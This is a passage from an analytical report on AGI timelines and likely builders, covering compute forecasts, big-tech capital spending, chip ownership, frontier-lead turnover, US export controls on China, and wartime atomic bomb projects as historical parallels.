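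At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today. During Apollo, NASA's budget reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware. Their yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about $2.2\times10^{10}$ operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expect chips to improve by 30% a year on this measure. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles their output:

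$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44\times10^{11}) \times (2.2\times10^{10}) \times (8.64\times10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Their second calculation starts from chips that companies will buy anyway. Hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and Nvidia's sales trend implied roughly another $230 billion of hardware a year. Together these would provide 27 million *H100-equivalents*, the processing power of that many H100s. Running them all for 100 days gives about $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP. The headline estimate of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP lies between the two results and is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

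Berg and Ho estimate that such a run would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could cover it, especially if the government used the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. This looks optimistic, because Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, allows 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027. At that rate, 27 million would draw about 15 gigawatts, and the project might have to spread the run over several regions or use fewer chips.

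Epoch AI's earlier report found a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP feasible by 2030, so reaching that size in 2027 would put the project about two years ahead of the trend. The size of this lead depends on the growth rate assumed. When Berg and Ho wrote, the largest model was Grok 3, from early 2025, at about $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP in mid-2029, but at fivefold growth, Epoch AI's estimate for language models since 2020, it would do so around the end of 2028, and the project would gain only a year.

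Pooling chips would help even without new money. Berg and Ho calculate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would give it four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project, a gain equal to about a year of growth.

These figures are years of training compute, and the date of AGI would move by less. A project two years ahead at fourfold annual growth has 16 times the compute its rivals would have, but it has had two fewer years to improve its algorithms. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 16-fold advantage would bring AGI forward by $\ln(16)/\ln(12)$, or 1.1 years. Pooling chips alone would bring it forward by about seven months.

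Berg and Ho give several reasons why even this may be too much. A government might start the project because of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. Heavy buying would raise prices. Developers also do a series of smaller runs before a very large one to find out what goes wrong, and each can take months. Extra chips do little to shorten that series, so a project that tried to increase training compute 500-fold in two and a half years could be left waiting for test results with most of its hardware idle.

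The state's advantage in money has shrunk since then. It was already small in the estimate, where Nvidia's projected sales of $230 billion nearly match Apollo's $244 billion, and in 2026 private capital spending exceeds both. Dean forecast that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres that year. Adding an Apollo-sized budget would raise the total by 41%. If that bought 41% more compute, it would save about seven weeks.

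The same money could do more for a single company. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An extra $244 billion would multiply that budget by seven, which would bring AGI about nine months closer. But chip factories can't expand that quickly, so many of the extra chips would be ones that Anthropic's rivals had hoped to buy. The subsidy would then affect who builds AGI more than when it is built.

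A government also has powers that no company can buy. It can put a data centre ahead of other customers for electricity, override local objections and order firms to merge their efforts. It now looks as if a state could contribute more through these powers than through its budget.

### The leader's share in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a leading company has enough compute to reach superintelligence in 2027. Dean's supplement projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth comes from chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories making 1.65 times as much chip area, with advanced packaging and high-speed memory as the main limits.

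The leader's share of that stock also grows, by a factor of 1.5 a year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Dean uses OpenAI as the example, with its share of the world's AI compute rising from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. If its share stayed at 5%, OpenAI would end 2027 with a quarter of the chips Dean forecasts. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it would need about nine more months to catch up with the forecast. The assumption that chips will concentrate in a few companies therefore makes the predicted date most of a year earlier.

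The forecast of the total supply has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in early January. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the count at around 20 million by May, while Dean's year-end figures imply about 25 million for that month. But the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, slightly faster than Dean forecast for 2025 and 2026.

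Dean's estimate of the leading company's share of compute was also close. He put it at 9% of the world's total from mid-2025 to early 2026, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI's analysis, puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the operational total.

The forecast of training runs is harder to defend. It includes a run of $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP finishing in February 2026, which is eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. A company might have carried out such a run without disclosing it. The leading companies may instead have had enough chips but used them for other things, such as serving customers. In that case, a correct forecast of a builder's compute would still give the wrong date.

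### Why growth may slow around 2030

A company with 20% of the world's AI chips can't increase its share 1.5-fold a year for long, because it would own all of them within four years. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the world's, which Dean also expects to slow. He thinks that after 2027 a shortage of silicon wafers would cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the company's compute growth would fall from 3.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year once its share stopped rising.

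The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this kind of limit part of his case for short timelines. His *Situational Awareness* estimates that compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold annually. He thinks this can't last much beyond the end of the decade, because by then developers will have made the one-off move to chips designed for AI, spending will be too large to multiply again, and many of the best technical researchers will already be working on the problem.

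Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by looking at costs. He expected a training run costing about $10 billion by 2028, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay for out of annual profits. The next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, comparable to the Apollo program, and the one after that would cost trillions. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. He concluded that either AI becomes useful enough by about 2030 to pay for its own expansion and speed up research, or progress slows. He put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, but said his estimate ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

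Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. If the requirement is equally likely to lie in any of the next several factors of ten, the chance of reaching it in a given year (the hazard rate) depends on how many factors of ten developers cover that year. When effective compute grows twelvefold a year, they cover about 1.1. If compute and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, developers would cover 0.35, and the hazard rate would fall by about two-thirds.

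That is a large fall, but it still leaves a considerable chance of AGI in the 2030s and 2040s, so "soon or much later" overstates it. Todd himself allows for a gradual slowdown. The starting assumption may also be wrong. Anyone who thinks the next factor of ten is especially likely to be enough should expect a steeper fall once developers pass it without success.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle when the slowdown will come. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It finds signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth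 would then require borrowing, cash reserves or higher revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It expects that once they can no longer grow by taking a larger share, continued scaling would require an economic transformation.

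A slowdown would also change would-be builders' prospects. Before it, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget is about a year behind and has little time to catch up before somebody reaches AGI. Afterwards, the gap in years is larger, but AGI is also further away, so an entrant has time to raise money or build chip factories. A state that can keep up heavy spending for ten years would gain more by doing so during the slowdown than by joining the present rush.

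### When expected automation sets the budget

Cotra and Davidson each assumed a spending path in advance. Davidson called the absence of profit incentives a significant weakness of his model. A model in which investors respond to what they expect AI to earn would include the effect of AI progress on investment as well as the effect of investment on AI progress.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three connected parts. In the first, spending on chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, that compute automates a growing share of the tasks people do and supplies more digital workers for each automated task. In the third, automation raises economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Investment cannot jump immediately because expanding quickly adds costs.

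The important difference from Cotra's model is that in GATE an imaginary *social planner* sets investment, choosing the path of saving and spending that gives people the highest total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. If more compute will automate valuable work, it's worth giving up consumption now to pay for it. Assumptions that make automation cheaper or more valuable therefore raise investment years before the automation happens, and the extra investment makes it happen sooner.

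In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner foresees everything correctly, so it can't overinvest in a boom that disappoints. In an optional addition, the planner is unsure how much compute automation needs and revises its beliefs as results come in. The model's designers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Real investors can also be too optimistic and buy more chips than AI's earnings will ever justify.

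GATE also has a single planner in place of rival companies or governments, because its designers wanted to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure. Real companies might invest less than the planner because they don't receive all the benefits of their research, an effect that another optional addition represents. They might also invest more because each wants to finish first, which leads to the duplicated effort that Loury found in patent races. GATE can't show which effect is larger. Its loop between expected returns, investment and automation describes link three better than a fixed spending path does, but any date taken from it depends on the assumption that a single, far-sighted investor pays for everything.

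### If ideas are the limit

All these models treat a better algorithm as a way to reduce the compute AGI needs. The deeper objection is that AGI may need an idea that present methods won't reach at any scale. When Cotra's report appeared, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a new paradigm would probably make her calculation obsolete, much as no amount of effort with the methods of 1900 would have produced a 1920 aeroplane. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened since, and that AI has improved with compute about as smoothly as Cotra expected.

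That is good evidence about the years since 2020, but it can't show that the trend extends to AGI. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, Kannegieter quotes a commenter who thinks developers already have more data and compute than they can use well and are held back by algorithms. Kannegieter agrees that a breakthrough in abstract reasoning would reduce the need for data and compute, but thinks AI is still a "major breakthrough or two away" from that.

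Algorithms play a large role even in the figures that favour compute. Alexander cites annual growth of 3.6-fold in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms supplied 46% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. More money buys chips more predictably than it buys better algorithms.

If AGI needs both enough compute and a missing idea, it arrives when the later of the two does. If the leader could afford the necessary run in 2030 but nobody found the idea until 2035, ten times the budget would save no time unless it sped up the search for the idea. It might, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Dean expects the leader to raise the share of its compute used for research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, when AI systems would be producing ideas faster than the company could test them.

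A five-year wait for the idea would also make the run affordable to poorer builders. A run that cost $10 billion in 2030 would cost $2.7 billion in 2035 if only chips improved, by 30% a year. If other algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, it would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. The leader's larger budget would still buy more attempts at finding the idea, but once somebody found it, many companies could afford to use it.

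## Measurements: who has the money and chips, and how fast others catch up

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, one at or near the best in the world. The largest technology companies more than tripled their capital spending, from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. These four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

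The next group includes Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI) and two firms that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave and Nebius. A German investment site compiled their plans in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | 92.5 |
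| SpaceX | 86 |
| CoreWeave | 38 |
| Nebius | 27 |

Only part of this money buys AI chips. Dean estimated that AI servers took 55% of Microsoft's capital spending in 2024, 42% of Google's and 33% of Amazon's, and expected all three percentages to rise. Late deliveries also hold spending back. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were behind schedule.

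The companies as a group also no longer have cash left over from their operations, as Epoch AI had projected. In the latest quarter, the five largest together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft's operations covered its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

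Spending plans are still growing. SpaceX intends to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is more than the $244 billion a year that an American project on the scale of Apollo would cost. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest companies to spend a combined $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to run $163 billion short of cash. They can borrow that much for a year or two, so if AGI arrives by 2028, today's big spenders will probably still be spending. If AGI takes fifteen years, AI will have to earn the money back for them to keep spending.

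### The price of a frontier cluster

The cost of the largest training cluster (the connected chips on which a company trains its biggest model) has roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates this trend to a $200 billion cluster in 2030. The figure is $30 billion if AI disappoints and investors stop at the clusters already under construction in 2025, and $1 trillion if they become convinced that AI will soon automate most work. A single training run costs much less, because these are purchase prices for hardware that the company keeps using afterwards.

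Amazon's entire capital budget for 2026 would just about cover the $200 billion cluster. A start-up would have to raise the money from investors, or persuade a company like Amazon to build the cluster and rent it to the start-up.

In Epoch AI's scenarios, more models are near the front when the largest training runs are more expensive. Epoch counts the models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In 2030 there are 3 of them in the cheap scenario, 11 in the middle one and 56 in the expensive one, because the enthusiasm that funds a trillion-dollar cluster also funds similar projects. The historical trend behind these counts is weak, and one company can train several such models. Still, the 2030 counts are a reason to doubt that rising costs alone will reduce the field to one or two builders.

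### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI calculated from chip sales and company accounts that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5%.

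Governments must own comparatively few chips. Outside China, the five American companies own more than three quarters of them, and the rest includes chips owned by xAI and many smaller cloud firms.

Estimates of China's share of computing power range from 5% to 15%, largely because they cover different things. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the United States 75% and China 15%, using Epoch AI's data on computing power by country. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, warns that its figures for China are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production since 2022, and gives the United States 72% and China about 10%.

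The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, and that total would be a tenth of the world's stock.

Who uses the chips matters more than who owns them in determining who builds AGI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

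| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone was using nearly as much computing power as all of China had. If the Chinese government had pooled the country's chips in one national effort, as Dean's forecast assumes for 2027, it would have had about as much as OpenAI.

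Differences in compute between the American companies are small when converted into time. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, which puts it eight weeks behind if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Even SpaceXAI would be only five months behind. OpenAI's fleet had grown 17-fold in two years, so a rival's position can change quickly if it signs a large enough contract.

Most of these contracts are with potential rivals. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Google and Amazon, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. If AGI is two years away, contracts already signed will supply many of the chips that train it. Over fifteen years, owners would have several chances to keep their chips or choose which company rents them.

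### How often the lead changes hands

Spending and chips would identify the builder if the company with the most of both always made the best model. Comparing models over several years requires a score that lasts longer than the usual benchmarks, which become too easy within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale for this purpose, according to Epoch AI.

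OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the end of June 2026 the top model had changed 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months. Yet from March 2023 to September 2026 the best model always came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

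The website Globaia uses the same index and counts 12 moves from one company to another since March 2023, so in at least five of the changes, a company replaced its own record holder. Some of the others may be noise. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places because of small measurement errors, and a company that releases a model in June can seem to overtake a rival that already has a better one but won't release it until July.

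A simple model shows how quickly knowledge of the present leader loses its value. Suppose three equal companies compete for the record, and whenever one loses it, either of the others is equally likely to take it. After $n$ changes of company, the chance that today's leader holds the record is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(-\frac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

With four changes a year, this comes to 37.5% after one year and 33.6% after two, hardly better than picking one of the three at random. Someone who expects AGI in two years should therefore pay little attention to which model is best this month, but can be much more confident that the builder will be one of the three.

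If AI starts to do most of the research, a company whose models speed up its own work might lengthen its lead instead of losing it after seven weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its historical rate, which may be an early case of this unless its rivals have sped up too.

Three and a half years without a new record holder is little evidence about who will build AGI if it is fifteen years away. If a company outside the three had a 5% chance of taking the record each year, there would be an 84% chance of seeing no new holder in three and a half years. At 20% a year, the chance would still be 46%, so what has happened so far fits either rate fairly well. But over fifteen years, the chance of at least one new holder is 54% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher rate. Over two years, it is only 10% and 36%.

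The group of three is also partly a product of hindsight. As of March 2023, only OpenAI had held the record, and anyone who took that as a sign of lasting dominance would have failed to predict that Anthropic and Google would hold it too.

We also can't infer from this history what a new technical approach would do. All the record holders were large neural networks, and their makers reached the top by using more compute on much the same methods and by improving on one another's ideas. This turnover shows that several companies can master a shared approach. If AGI needs a different approach, the first company to find it might keep its lead for years because nobody else understands how the system works.

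Even under the present approach, chips alone have not been enough. At the end of 2025, Meta was using the equivalent of a million H100s and xAI's Grok 4 was the largest known training run, but neither company has held the record. Staff, research methods or the choice of what to train for must account for some of the difference.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are

A company can keep its model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, so that anybody can run a copy. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Their scores differed by 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

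Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Researchers measure such a lag by finding how long ago the leader first matched the score of the follower's best model. The result depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as on the difference in quality, so the same gap in points corresponds to fewer months when the frontier advances quickly.

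A newcomer can download a model that was near the frontier four months ago without paying for its training. This makes it cheaper to start a company or a national programme, though the newcomer still needs staff and chips to train a better model. Such downloads are possible only while developers keep publishing their weights, and developers have less reason to do so as models become more valuable or dangerous.

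Chinese developers have stayed this close with far fewer chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the resulting lead in capabilities at about seven months. At twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of eleven months.

Waiting explains part of the discrepancy. Because algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer seven months behind can match an old score with about half the operations. That leaves a factor of five to explain. American companies use much of their compute for things other than final training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, many of which a follower doesn't need to repeat. A follower can also train on answers from the leader's models and put most of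 its chips into one good training run.

Benchmark scores therefore understate the compute gap between the two countries. They measure how good one copy of a model is, while a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies and test ten times as many ideas. If AGI takes one large training run that a follower can soon afford, seven months is a fair estimate of the delay. If it instead takes huge numbers of AI systems doing research for months, the Chinese lag may be longer than any benchmark has shown, and it may start to grow.

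### Export controls as a way to choose the builder

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are an attempt to influence who builds AGI, or at least to stop China from building it, and the case for them depends on when AGI arrives.

Dario Amodei made that case in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would get the chips, and if Chinese companies did too, there would be two leading powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its AI into military uses. If Chinese companies did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and their lead might last because the AI could help build better AI. He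 thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips from China, so he considered them the most important factor in which outcome occurred.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in the controls. His argument also depends heavily on his timeline. The controls only have to delay China until someone in America succeeds, which he thought would take about two years. On that timeline, a delay of a few months matters a great deal, especially if AI speeds up its own development. Transformer makes a more modest case that even seven months would be valuable, because the government and companies could use the time to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

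By late 2026 his condition about chips seems largely to hold. China probably has a few million H100-equivalents, but they belong to many companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. OpenAI had more than 81,000 in total at the end of 2023. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so they may be able to use considerably more than they own. Epoch AI leaves these rented chips out of its estimates.

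It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls have caused. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter, apparently one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones and that Huawei's system gives about half as much computing power per dollar. Together, these factors account for most of a tenfold gap, and the difference in investment is the larger factor. But companies that can't buy the best chips have less reason to invest. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on chips were his problem and that money never had been. Chinese developers also have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

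### Chinese production and American sales in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch thinks the share could be at most 6%.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. They need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly), and China makes very little of it. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

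Huawei's chips also trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts the lag at five to ten years. Even so, some Chinese developers have begun to train models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

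The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip with the processing power of an H100 and more memory. Chinese companies then waited months for permission to order it, and at first received permission only for specific institutions and uses. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world, as Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports. In November, the rules still prohibited direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop them from using those chips remotely, according to LaC News24.

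Large H200 sales could change China's position within a year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Adding them to a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents would multiply it by 2.5. If China's effective compute would otherwise have grown twelvefold a year, that increase equals about four months of growth. It equals more months if growth would have been slower, and export controls are meant to slow it.

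Such sales would probably affect who builds AGI more than when it is built. Chip production is limiting AI in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Some of the chips sold to China would therefore otherwise have gone to American data centres.

### If AGI comes after 2030

The controls constrain China less the longer AGI takes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Huawei also plans to stack circuits vertically from 2030 to fit more of them into a chip without the machines it can't buy. The commenter who expects China to be well behind in 2027 gives it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have built its own advanced lithography machines, and American data centres might be short of electricity, which China has in abundance.

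These are guesses about factories that don't exist yet. Nvidia and its suppliers will also improve, and Epoch AI sees no way for Huawei to close the gap this decade. So Ord's point that years of controls give China time to build its own chip industry matters mainly if AGI arrives well into the 2030s or later.

The export controls may also have sped up the growth of the Chinese chip industry that will eventually make them ineffective. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that stricter controls coincided with faster Chinese chip development and with models designed to need less compute. Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise by at least 60% in 2026, to around $12 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from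 Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its next chip.

So far, though, Chinese chips have mainly replaced American ones inside China, and the share of the world's computing power that Chinese companies own has fallen over time. The Chinese government might also have funded a domestic chip industry even without export controls, since it wanted one for other reasons. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the controls have increased Chinese chipmakers' sales within China, but only weak evidence that they have improved China's position in the world.

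The best chip policy for the US and for China depends on when AGI will arrive. If it will arrive by 2028, selling H200s gives Chinese developers extra chips when they matter most. If it will arrive in 2040, those chips will be scrap by then, and selling them now might keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia and deprive Huawei of customers. Tom's Hardware describes Beijing's dilemma between supporting Chinese chipmakers and keeping Chinese AI companies competitive. Early AGI would be a reason to let those companies buy Nvidia's chips. The government has been pushing data centres to use domestic chips, which makes most sense if the race will last long enough for the chipmakers to catch up.

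## Historical cases: how expected dates and builders affected each other before AI

During the Second World War, Britain, the United States and Germany each had to decide how much to spend on developing an atomic bomb that might not be ready before the fighting ended. Their guesses about when it would be ready helped determine who built it.

### The bomb that Britain expected in time

Britain's estimate came in July 1941 from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the government had asked to study nuclear weapons. The committee concluded in its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941) that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The chemical company ICI thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee warned that any considerable delay in starting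 would delay the bomb by the same amount.

American uranium research was still small, and some of its leaders doubted it belonged in a war effort. James Conant, who led the government's defence research committee, had argued for shelving it until after the war. In September 1941, after seeing plans for a definite weapon, he said America had to build it first, according to the Nuclear Museum (2014).

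Conant's superior, Vannevar Bush, took the British findings to President Roosevelt on October 9. According to the US Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. A committee of American scientists then checked the British results and confirmed the main points, though it was less optimistic. On December 6, Conant announced an "all out" effort. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the project, that this was because Bush had decided the chance of having bombs to use during the war was high enough to justify the effort.

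The expected date of the atomic bomb attracted resources, and with them a new builder. In mid-1941 Britain understood the bomb better than the United States did, but the United States had far more money and built it.

The expected date was only one of several influences. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the day after Conant's announcement, and the Nuclear Museum regards large-scale work as inevitable from then on, though Roosevelt didn't approve the plans for full-scale production until June 1942. The British report had also persuaded Americans that a bomb was possible at all, and we can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the date. The MAUD Committee also argued that, whatever the date, no country would want to be without such a weapon, even if the war ended first.

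Fear of Germany may have mattered more than any of these. According to the Department of Energy, Roosevelt had approved the first uranium research in 1939 because he didn't want Hitler to be the only leader with atomic bombs. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project. He thinks that without those reports there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

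ICI's forecast, which helped start the project, was too optimistic. In March 1942 Bush expected to finish in 1944. By June 1943 he was telling Roosevelt that it would take until January 1945, and at the end of 1944 the project's estimate was early August 1945. The first test took place in July 1945, a year and a half after ICI's date and two months after Germany surrendered. Each delay came after the government had committed more money and people, and no delay led the government to stop. If ICI had correctly forecast four years in 1941, Conant might have gone on arguing that the work should wait.

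The project also shows how a builder with a very large budget can save time by developing several methods at once. In May 1942 Conant counted five methods of making bomb material, all about equally likely to work. Taking all five to production would commit $500 million, but he feared that dropping any one could cause a serious delay, since nobody knew which would be fastest. The government went ahead with several, though it gave up on centrifuges, which are now the cheapest way to enrich uranium but weren't the quickest to develop. A poorer builder would have had to pick one method without knowing whether it was the fastest.

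### The bomb that Germany expected too late

German officials asked the same question a few months later and got the opposite answer. The army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, had run the country's uranium research since September 1939. While Germany was winning, the office had little reason to ask for a new weapon. According to Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*, it first asked its scientists when a bomb could be ready in the winter of 1941–42, after a Soviet counterattack and war with the United States had made a quick victory unlikely. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take a great deal of resources and would not be ready soon. Army Ordnance decided to keep the research in laboratories rather than build factories.

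In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) add that an order went out in December 1941 to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army then handed the project back to the Reich Research Council, which had started it. In June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that a bomb was out of reach, and only then launched the V-2 rocket programme. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, while the nuclear project received about 10 million during the whole war.

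Here too the expected date affected who the builder would be, but in this case a late date kept a possible builder, Germany, out. How much the date mattered is disputed. Popp and colleagues point out that nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked this out in a few days in early 1940, and their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee. Without anything comparable, German officials could not have made an informed decision to build a bomb, whatever date they expected. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme never started, and they reject Walker's view that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

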